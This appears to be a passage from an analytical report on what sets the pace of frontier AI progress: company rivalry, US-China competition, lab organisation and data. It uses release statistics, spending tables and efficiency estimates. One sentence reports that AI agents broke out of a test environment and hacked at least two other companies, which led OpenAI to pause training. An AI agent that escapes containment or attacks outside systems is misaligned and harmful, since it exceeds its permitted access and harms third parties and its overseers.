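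These witnesses know the industry well, but they also have a stake in what people believe about it. "Our rivals would overtake us" is a convenient answer when critics ask a company why it doesn't slow down. A coordinated slowdown might also be profitable. The cartel in Zhang and colleagues' game releases fewer models because that raises joint profit, and Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might forbid AI companies from agreeing among themselves to pause. The signatories are also few and self-selected. On the first evening they made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google's AI division, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces.

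Amodei's concession deserves more weight than the rest because it counts against his own company. It implies that Anthropic's successes have sped up AI progress, which is awkward for a company whose founders hoped to make the technology safer.

Other parts of the testimony fit the commercial view less well. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, yet it remains at the frontier. OpenAI paused model training in July 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Apparently a leading developer can slow down for a while and survive. In his September essay, Amodei also attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Competition may well be the underlying reason companies pursued that ability, but Amodei doesn't say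 that rivalry had intensified.

The letter and the essays are mostly about what stops a company from slowing down now, and they provide much less evidence about how fast AI would have improved if the companies had never competed.

### Earlier releases or faster progress

A sceptic could accept most of this and still argue that competition affects when models come out far more than what they can do. Release data give this objection some support. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 8 flagship models from seven developers in 2023, released an average of 38 days apart; 12 in 2024, 29 days apart; 24 in 2025, 14 days apart; and 23 in the first half of 2026, 8 days apart.

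Zhang and colleagues' account of releases helps to interpret these numbers. A developer waits until it has an improvement large enough to be worth launching. If there are N developers, each improving at a rate g and launching improvements of size Δ, then

average gap between releases ≈ Δ / (N × g)

Shorter gaps can therefore mean faster progress, more developers or smaller improvements. Segreto's list of developers was the same in 2025 and 2026, and the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by a steady 14 points a year. If the number of developers and the rate of progress did not change, the fall in the gap from 14 days to 8 means that developers split the same progress into more releases, and the typical improvement became about two fifths smaller.

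The exact numbers depend on what counts as a flagship. *Plotting AI model release cadence* uses a stricter definition and counts 44 major releases from five developers between early 2023 and mid-2026. By that definition, only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases.

Changes in the lead are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for even four months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This shows that OpenAI's rivals caught up. But the frontier rises by 14 points a year, or less than 2 points in seven weeks, so a new leader needs only a small improvement.

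Some of these changes in the lead happen too quickly for the new leading model to have been built in response. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was released 16 days after the date Epoch AI lists for Google's model. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so OpenAI must have developed most of o3's capability before Google's release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have affected at most the launch date.

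If competition makes AI more capable, the effect has to come before release, when developers decide how much to spend and what to work on. The surge in AI chip sales in 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed Google and brought new companies into the field, is a better place to look for this effect than release intervals. Those chips were available for later training runs regardless of launch dates.

Competition may also affect which abilities improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures, and checked that more frequent releases weren't creating a false impression of speed. Progress had accelerated on three of them, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. Programming is also where customers are most sensitive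 to capability, with a θ of 3.0 in Zhang and colleagues' data, against 1.5 to 2.3 for most other uses and 0.5 for trivia. A developer worried about losing customers would therefore have good reason to improve programming first.

But programming and mathematics also suit reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. Mathematics accelerated too, although OpenRouter shows no sign of a comparable market for it. Developers probably chose their targets based on both what they could sell and what they knew how to train.

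Demand could also explain the surge in chip purchases. ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted such a product, and even a company with no competitors might have bought more chips to serve them. Google's behaviour is the best reason to doubt that demand was enough. Google had a similar model and an enormous number of users, but it acted only when another company threatened its search business. Microsoft, which had a smaller search business to protect, saw an opportunity and invested early. Rivalry seems to have mattered most to Google because it had the most to lose from change.

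## The case that rivalry between states sets the pace

Governments have a reason to hurry that companies lack, because a country that falls behind in AI may become unable to defend itself. On the state-rivalry view, this fear determines how fast AI advances. A government that thinks its security is at stake can keep spending when a company would stop for lack of money or expected profit, and it can remove legal obstacles that companies can't.

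Armed forces already rely on AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) recounts that in February 2026, a Pentagon system combining Anthropic's Claude with Palantir software helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In tests, a team of 20 using the system worked as fast as the 2,000-person team of the 2003 Iraq war. Späth concludes that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post", meaning the leader takes most of the reward.

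### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems far more capable than people to arrive within years and to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He thought a lead of a few months might then decide a war. He argued that once enough scientists, executives and officials saw this coming, the US government would take charge, because private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and officials would not leave so powerful a weapon to a chief executive.

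He predicted that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government could do this through a joint venture, or through contracts like those between the Defense Department and Boeing, without outright nationalisation.

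Aschenbrenner expected a sudden build-up. His model was the Covid pandemic, which American officials played down in February 2020, soon before Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. If he is right about how governments behave, a small public budget today is weak evidence about the budget two years from now, and his forecast is hard to test before its deadline.

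Some of the language he expected soon appeared. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a congressional commission urged lawmakers to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to advanced AI first. By February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was describing the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

Government action has lagged behind the language. *How did Leopold do?*, a scorecard from March 2026, rated the government's response as behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, though it found that competition between the two countries had intensified as he predicted. Claude did most of the analysis for the scorecard, and readers disputed some of its grades. Nine months later, the leading developers are still separate companies selling rival models. Washington also took a step that Aschenbrenner had specifically warned against when it authorised the sale of 70,000 of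 Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, as Dubach recounts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

He was more accurate about state control. By April 2026 the US government had become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop one of its principles on how customers may use its AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). During that dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president power over private industry. Nationalisation is now a matter of political debate as well. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to support it, while the R Street Institute's *The United States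 Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it.

But these disputes are about who controls AI, and control can slow development as easily as speed it up. A government that cared only about beating China would probably not blacklist one of its own leading developers.

### What governments have done

Officials in both countries treat AI leadership as a national priority. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson called the possible loss of that lead a "national security threat". Both remarks appear in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in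 the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.

In 2017, China's State Council set its own goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese officials now publicly reject the language of a race. A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to the American debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", although a government trying to catch up would have good reason to say this whether or not it was racing.

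A state can change the pace of AI progress by funding research, buying AI systems, approving power plants and data centres, subsidising chips, admitting foreign researchers, or leaving developers largely unregulated. The United States has used all of these tools since the start of 2025, though not always in ways that speed it up.

The main funding programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with *Executive Order 14363*. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", but its purpose is to apply AI to science. The Department of Energy is to train scientific models on federal datasets, link its supercomputers to automated laboratories, and work on problems such as fusion and new materials. Hendrix (2025) notes in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* that the AI Action Plan had already called such datasets a "national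 strategic asset". Genesis does not aim to build a better general-purpose model, though it could eventually help advance frontier AI because its subjects include semiconductors.

The order also specifies seven times that its provisions depend on available appropriations. The programme nevertheless had 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its head, Darío Gil, has had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research money to the programme, as Clare Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

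Government purchases have been strategically important but commercially small. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Späth reports that military use during the Iran campaign peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, roughly what 80,000 heavy civilian users consume. That many users is a tiny fraction of Gemini's user base.

On power and data centres, Trump ordered faster federal permits for large sites in July 2025 and offered developers federal land. He backed rapid expansion again in September 2026 despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). States, local authorities and grid operators control many approvals, which limits what federal support can achieve. On chips, the government acquired its Intel stake in August 2025 for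 nearly $9 billion, using money it had awarded the company under earlier programmes.

Rivalry with China does not seem to govern every American policy decision. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire many of their foreign engineers.

Regulation has stayed light. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

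China's main AI policy, AI Plus, focuses on adoption. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services. This should create a large market for Chinese developers and so indirectly fund better models. But a factory can meet the target with a cheap open-weight model that is well behind the frontier.

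### Public and private money

The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $1.2 billion for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, the largest new sum the administration has sought for Genesis-related work. FedScoop reports that the money would pay for several AI supercomputers. The House's spending bill did not fund the office.

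The grants are smaller. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a $293 million call for research teams, and *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports a later round of awards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) gives the rough scale of private spending on infrastructure, and Epoch AI gives a more exact figure for Anthropic.

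| Spending in the United States | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | |
| Energy Department AI investments | $320 million | December 2025 | FedScoop |
| Genesis call for research teams | $293 million | 2026 | Wilkinson |
| Further Genesis project awards | $159 million | October 2026 | Graham |
| Awards to early-career researchers | $96 million | October 2026 | Graham |
| Energy Department computing research, all purposes | $1.12 billion | Fiscal year 2026 | House Science Committee |
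| New AI and quantum office (requested only) | $1.2 billion | Fiscal year 2027 | House Science Committee |
| **Private** | | | |
| Companies' tools and compute credits for Genesis | $2.4 billion | October 2026 | Wilkinson |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Technology companies' AI infrastructure | Hundreds of billions | September 2026 | Rugaber and colleagues |

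The first four rows total at most $868 million, since some of the awards may overlap. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about eight days. The $1.2 billion that the House declined to provide would cover about 11 days.

Private companies have pledged more to Genesis than the government has awarded in these grants, with Nvidia alone promising $1 billion. The pledges are software and computing credits, which probably cost the companies less than their stated value and may win them future customers. Still, it is odd for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to depend so heavily on donations from the industry it is supposed to lead.

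The table leaves out classified spending and understates what the government already owns. The Energy Department ran the three fastest machines on the November 2025 TOP500 list of supercomputers, although AI companies seldom enter theirs. Chinese public spending is harder to count, because provinces, state banks and state-backed funds all contribute. The national AI investment fund that China set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which is a large sum for start-ups but less than Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter.

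### Which came first

State urgency mostly came after the recent acceleration in AI, which suggests that it did not set it off. Training compute has grown rapidly since 2020 and chip sales surged from 2023, but the AI Action Plan, AI Plus and the Genesis Mission all date from the second half of 2025. The growth rate of training compute has not jumped since then, and Amodei attributed the faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI itself.

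China's 2017 plan is a useful test because it made AI leadership a national goal five years before ChatGPT. Yet the first chatbot with a mass market came from an American company whose government had no comparable plan. The US chip subsidies of 2022 also preceded ChatGPT, and the first broad export controls on AI chips came a few weeks before it. But a new chip factory takes years to produce anything, so the subsidies can't explain the surge of 2023.

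Aschenbrenner describes the same order of events. He credits start-ups with turning AI from an academic project into a commercial one, and he expects the state to move only after private progress has frightened it. He is therefore forecasting what will set the pace from the late 2020s onwards, not explaining the years since 2020, so the small public budgets in the table do not refute his argument.

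State support might also sustain a trend that it did not start. Growth would continue smoothly after 2025 if government programmes made no difference, but also if they arrived just as developers were running short of power and building sites. The growth rates alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether there is a race

In July 2024, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Aschenbrenner, accepting most of his premises but denying that they lead to a government takeover. He compares AI to electricity, which also spread quickly, gave enormous power to the countries that had it, and became essential to every tank and missile factory, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Tabarrok says the same of explosives, steel, computing and the internet. In each case the state became a customer, and often wasn't the largest one.

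His explanation is that a government can usually protect a military advantage by guarding only the last steps of production. A foreign power that has electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right blueprints and engineers. The US government can leave power stations in private hands and still keep the bomber secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the supply chain.

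The disagreement is mainly about how much work it takes to turn a general AI model into a weapon. If a model is more like electricity, armed forces have to combine it with their own data, software and equipment, which they can keep secret while buying the model on the open market. If it is more like a finished bomb, anyone who steals it has the weapon, and the state will want to control the laboratory that made it. Unlike electricity, a model is a file, so a spy could copy in an afternoon what cost billions of dollars to train, which supports Aschenbrenner's view.

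The targeting system used against Iran fits Tabarrok's description better. Claude was a commercial model that the Pentagon combined with Palantir's software and its own military intelligence. A much more capable model might require less supporting software and intelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects.

The internet is an awkward example for Tabarrok because it began as a network funded by the US Defense Department, though it still doesn't resemble a Manhattan Project. Its history suggests that a state can be essential to a technology's early development and then let companies set the pace, a pattern that wouldn't show up in a comparison of this year's budgets.

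Other sceptics doubt that the United States and China want the same thing. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a 2026 podcast with the analysts Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, examines why the two countries have chosen different AI strategies. AI Plus is good evidence of a difference, since its targets concern how widely people use AI. China has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests it will accept less compute now to build up its own chipmakers. A government expecting a decisive breakthrough within two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could get.

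The United States and China can still put pressure on each other even if their goals differ. American officials who believe China is racing may hurry even if it isn't, and China's government may in turn see this as a threat. So the sceptics can be right about China's strategy but wrong to conclude that rivalry has no effect on the pace.

Abiri (2025) makes the more damaging charge, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that companies and politicians use the race to argue against regulation. In its March 2025 submission to the US officials drafting the AI Action Plan, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote in its own submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". That year Congress also considered, but did not enact, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said the United States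 needed to avoid losing to China.

A self-interested warning about China can still be true, and China's progress is real. But if companies want fewer rules so that they can sell products sooner, and mention China because it persuades legislators, then the underlying cause is commercial competition rather than state rivalry. The Trump administration also has reasons to favour AI that have nothing to do with China. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump, at the signing of the accord, praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth".

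### Permission and protection

Defenders of the state-rivalry view can answer that the table of budgets measures the wrong thing. Companies already have the money, but they need government permission to build and protection from rules, spies and foreign competitors. This support can matter a great deal while costing the treasury almost nothing.

Training compute at the frontier doubles every 5.2 months. If a shortage of permits delayed every developer's next data centre by six months, the largest training runs would fall behind the trend by a factor of about 2.2 and stay there until the builders caught up. The $1.2 billion request would add about 3% to Anthropic's yearly compute spending at its current rate, and far less to the industry's. This comparison may overstate the effect of the delay, since developers could shift work to existing sites or build abroad, but offsetting a delay of that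 kind would take very large subsidies.

The US government also protects its AI developers abroad. Abiri describes how the Trump administration has pressed allies to loosen their AI rules and threatened to leave international agreements. American developers sell worldwide, so this could spare them costs that no domestic subsidy would cover.

Abiri disputes part of this reply, arguing that well-designed regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. If he is right, light regulation has gained the United States little speed. But much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, and it may not apply to an industry where the state of the art changes every few weeks. His own account of the lobbying also weakens his argument, since companies would be unlikely to spend so much effort resisting rules they expected to help them.

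It is harder to show that governments gave their permission because of rivalry. Trump and Johnson both cited China when they resisted tighter regulation, which is direct evidence of motive, even if politicians don't always give their real reasons. But the United States might have approved the data centres even without a foreign rival, for growth and investment. Cases where rivalry overcame a strong domestic reason to refuse would be stronger evidence. Data centres may become such a case, since Trump has continued to back them despite opposition that is now widespread in both American parties.

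## The case that the organisation of research sets the pace

The leading American developers work under the same government, sell to many of the same customers and compete with one another, so rivalry between countries or companies doesn't easily explain why some of them do better than others. Money doesn't explain it either. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending on compute for 2026 at $145 billion, while Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or about $40 billion a year. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, revised its main capability index in October. Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, scores only 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Google has plenty of money and chips, and its Gemini 4 Argon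 scored 50.

The two sums are not strictly comparable, since Meta is buying equipment that lasts for years and also runs social networks and advertising. Even so, a company with far more to spend ended up well behind. On the organisational view, the reason is that laboratories differ in how they allocate chips, who works with whom, who can cancel a failing project, and how knowledge enters and leaves.

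### How organisation could change the pace

Suppose a laboratory divides its chips equally among ten teams, each training its own model. Each model might score 50% on a test where a single run using all the chips would score 69%, based on the relationship between compute and test scores that Mertens and colleagues measured. Getting the higher score requires no new method, but it does require a manager who can make nine teams give up their chips. Frontier runs concentrate a great deal of computing power on one model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to keep 100,000 of them busy for more than 100 days.

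Putting everything into one run is dangerous if the recipe is bad, and a company's own record is not a reliable guide to whether it is. When Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, adjusting for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. It is therefore worth testing recipes on small models and abandoning the poor ones before the full run. Ten trials, each using 1% of the full run's compute, would increase total compute by only 10%. But somebody must have the authority to stop a project that colleagues have worked on for months. There is little public evidence about who has it, because companies seldom announce the runs they cancel.

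Putting researchers and engineers on one team should help with ideas whose value appears only at scale. Engineers struggling to run a large model, for example, would have had more reason to try multi-query attention than researchers working with small ones. Separating them can also leave a finished invention unused, as Google's chatbot was before ChatGPT.

When researchers change jobs, they take with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. Their old employer keeps its records and remaining staff, so some of this knowledge ends up at both companies. This helps lagging companies catch up. Whether it also speeds up the frontier is less clear, since the company that loses the researchers may slow down. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) links Google's difficulties last summer to an exodus of senior researchers, including its chief scientist.

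Publication spreads ideas more widely than job changes do, but secrecy lets a company profit from an invention and so gives it a reason to pay for the next one. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, then kept those of their successor, Muse Spark, private. *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the details Meta withheld.

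Mertens and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much sharing matters. Between the best model at the start of their sample and the best at the end, efficiency gains common to the whole field added 0.7 to the log-odds of the test score. The difference between the two developers' own methods added 0.3. An industry that kept every method secret would probably have advanced more slowly. Publication doesn't account for all of the shared gains, which also include ideas that spread through hiring and ideas that several companies found independently.

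### From universities to companies

The largest organisational change in AI research has been its move from universities to companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) documents this shift. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By 2021 the average company model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

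Rising costs are the obvious explanation for why AI research moved to companies. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, far beyond any ordinary research grant. If cost were the only reason, the move would be a result of progress and not a cause of it. Bigger models worked better, universities couldn't afford them, and so researchers moved to the companies that had the chips.

Companies made some important discoveries that universities could have afforded, such as Google's transformer, which needed only one machine to train. Besides chips, Google had well-paid researchers and engineers who could work on the same problem for as long as it took. A doctoral student usually needs a result of their own to publish, which makes it harder for a university to put fifty people on one model. Cost and organisation then reinforced each other, because companies showed that large models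 worked and raised money for larger ones, which made it even more expensive to take part.

Whether universities and other small developers will fall further behind depends partly on what is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending keeps growing exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper computation and better algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100%, but it doesn't close on many measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

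If frontier training costs keep rising at their present rate, a developer on a fixed budget will have about 500 times less compute than the leaders after five years. Based on Mertens and colleagues' relationship between compute and test scores, its model would score 10% on a hard test where the frontier model scores 50%. On an easier test where the frontier model scores 99%, the smaller developer's model would score about 92%, which looks close but means it makes eight times as many mistakes.

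### Meta before and after its reorganisation

Llama 4 disappointed many people when Meta released it in April 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise some of its published scores. Two months after the release, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then recruited from rival laboratories with pay packages reportedly worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

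The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points (*Muse Spark*, 2026), behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 on its release.

The best comparison available to the organisational view is Meta before and after it reorganised its AI research, because its chief executive, advertising income, main rivals and government all stayed the same. Reasoning models had been on sale since September 2024, but Meta took another year and a half to release one. A shortage of resources doesn't convincingly explain that delay, because Meta already had money and chips when it produced Llama 4.

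Meta changed more than its structure, though. Forlini reports that its planned capital spending for 2026 was 101% higher than the year before. Meta had also hired new people at enormous cost, so we can't tell from the comparison whether better structure or better staff made the difference. Maverick did not reason before answering, so part of the jump from 18 to 52 comes from adopting a method that Meta's competitors already used.

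Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild of the company's pre-training methods, including the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the selection of data. Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them, and calculated that the new methods needed less than a tenth of the compute to match Maverick. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency across the field improves tenfold a year, and Muse Spark came out a year after Maverick. The rebuild may therefore have done little more than keep Meta moving at the industry's usual speed, although the Llama 4 episode suggests that even this was not guaranteed.

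Meta soon changed the new structure. In March 2026, it set up a separate engineering group under another executive to build what a memo called "the data engine" for its models. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets on Wang. If so, it's hard to tell which structure was responsible for the models that followed.

Meta hasn't clearly caught up either. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put the July version 9 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. Muse Wonder, which appeared in October, is 14 points behind the top score on Artificial Analysis' revised index, although Zuckerberg said at its release that Meta had reached the frontier, and another testing firm, Vals, ranked the model first on cybersecurity tasks. The two gaps are on different scales, so they don't prove that Meta fell further behind, but the revised index relies more on private questions,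 which are harder to prepare for.

Meta has done better with cheap models. Muse Ember matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index at about a third of the cost per task. Generous pricing may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that Meta's new methods have so far helped its cheap models more than its frontier models.

### xAI's late start

Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had created a mass market. Sacra reports in *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage* that the company built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. It released Grok 3 in early 2025 and Grok 4 that July. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4's training run remains the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

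xAI faced the same rivals as everyone else, bought chips from the same supplier and could read the same papers. It did not have the same amount of compute, and that is the main difficulty in crediting its structure. *Grok 3 Scales Up* treats the model as evidence that more training compute still works, which is what the inputs view would predict. A late entrant also has an advantage that has nothing to do with management, since others have already paid to find out which methods work.

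Other companies could have raised as much money as xAI and ordered the same chips, but a decision that passes through several committees takes longer. If xAI built its data centre quickly because its owner could commit billions of dollars at once, then the two explanations are compatible, with its organisation as an underlying cause of its progress and its compute as an immediate one.

The company's later history is harder to fit to a simple account. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* describes the restructuring that Musk announced in March. Musk had conceded that Grok was behind in programming, and xAI hired two executives from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. By the end of March, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left, including the head of pre-training (The Next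 Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026).

xAI's results improved after its founding researchers left, although the organisational view suggests that losing their knowledge should have hurt it. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reports on the July model, which scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, 6 points behind the leader. In August, Grok 4.6 roughly matched OpenAI's best public model. By then, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The new staff may have been better than the old, or combining a programming product with a research laboratory may have worked as intended. SpaceX was also supplying far more money and computing power than a company of xAI's age would normally have.

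Grok's rise was part of a wider convergence. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) found that six laboratories had a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. The six included a Chinese start-up, a social media company and a division of a rocket maker. If such different organisations can reach similar scores within weeks of each other, organisational structure may matter less than its advocates think. The revised index weakens this argument because it shows larger gaps, and Anthropic and OpenAI held its top five places in October.

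### How much compute leaves unexplained

Individual cases can't show how common such differences are. Mertens and colleagues measured them across 809 models by fitting this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The developer effect is how much better a company's models perform than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing a developer effect by b and raising 10 to the power of the result converts it into a multiple of compute. A developer with a multiple of 10 gets as much from one unit of compute as small developers get from ten units.

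| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Statistically distinguishable from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 60 | Yes |
| Microsoft | about 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2 | No |

Some developers seem to know something that others don't. Developer effects explain about 14% of the differences in scores across all the models, and up to 34% when the sample contains only major developers. But the companies with the largest multiples are known mostly for smaller models, and the estimates for the companies that usually lead the frontier are too uncertain to rank. xAI's estimate is 13, but the true value could be anywhere from a fifth to several hundred.

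Even taken at face value, these advantages are small compared with the growth in compute. OpenAI's multiple is about 2.2 times Meta's, an advantage Meta could have offset in about six months by increasing its training compute at the frontier's usual rate. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of GPT-4.5's performance to its compute.

This is evidence against the idea that frontier developers lead because of secret methods. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that organisation sets the pace, because the equation takes each model's compute as given. If a company persuades investors to fund a larger data centre, builds it quickly and then pools its chips in one run, the resulting gain appears in the equation as compute, not as part of the company's developer effect.

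The developer effect also includes things that aren't really organisation, such as a good dataset or a stronger model to learn from. Because each company gets a single effect for the whole period, the gains from a reorganisation would mostly end up in the remainder. The sample ends in March 2025, a month before Llama 4, and leaves out reasoning models, so it can't test Meta's recovery. The training compute for most of the frontier companies' models is an outsider's estimate, but the main result held when the researchers removed those models.

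### Explanations written afterwards

People tend to judge a company's structure by how good its models are. In 2025, xAI's speed in building its data centre looked like a sign of superior organisation, but by March 2026 its founder was calling the company badly built. Commentators on Google have changed their minds nearly as quickly. Admiring accounts of older laboratories such as Bell Labs have the same problem, because few people write books about laboratories that had similar habits but produced nothing.

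Chance alone could produce many of the differences that these stories are meant to explain. If the 41-fold spread among models from the same developer follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two equally well-run companies that each released one model would typically differ about fivefold in efficiency, which is more than the gap between Meta and xAI in the table. This calculation probably overstates the role of luck at the frontier, because some of the spread comes from models built for special purposes and companies take more care over their flagships. Even so, one good or bad release is weak evidence about the organisation behind it.

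Forecasts are a fairer test. In August 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". The model came out in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), and a month later it was not among the top five on the revised index. In April, Meta presented Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company would confirm its methods on each model before training a larger one. Muse Wonder was considerably better than Meta's earlier models, but the company still trailed the leaders.

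The success of Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by luck, because they have stayed ahead of richer companies over many releases. Better organisation is a plausible reason, but the pressure on these companies was never quite equal. Meta and Google still have advertising revenue if their models disappoint, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would have little else to sell. That pressure may be why Anthropic and OpenAI organised themselves around a few large models.

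## How much of the progress comes from data

A developer that gets more out of its chips than another may have better methods or better data. Estimates of software progress don't separate the two. Researchers have usually called this progress "algorithmic", although some of it comes from better training data. The distinction matters because anyone can use a published algorithm for free, but a developer that wants thousands of worked examples from doctors or programmers has to pay for them, and it needs a reason to do so.

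### The argument that data explains most of it

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most algorithmic progress is data progress. In his Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of 231 language models, calls Millidge's argument the best one for that view.

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. He writes that their designs and training methods are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better, and that matching it with Llama 2's data would take many times the compute. He attributes the difference to the datasets. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic data (material generated by AI models), much of it mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

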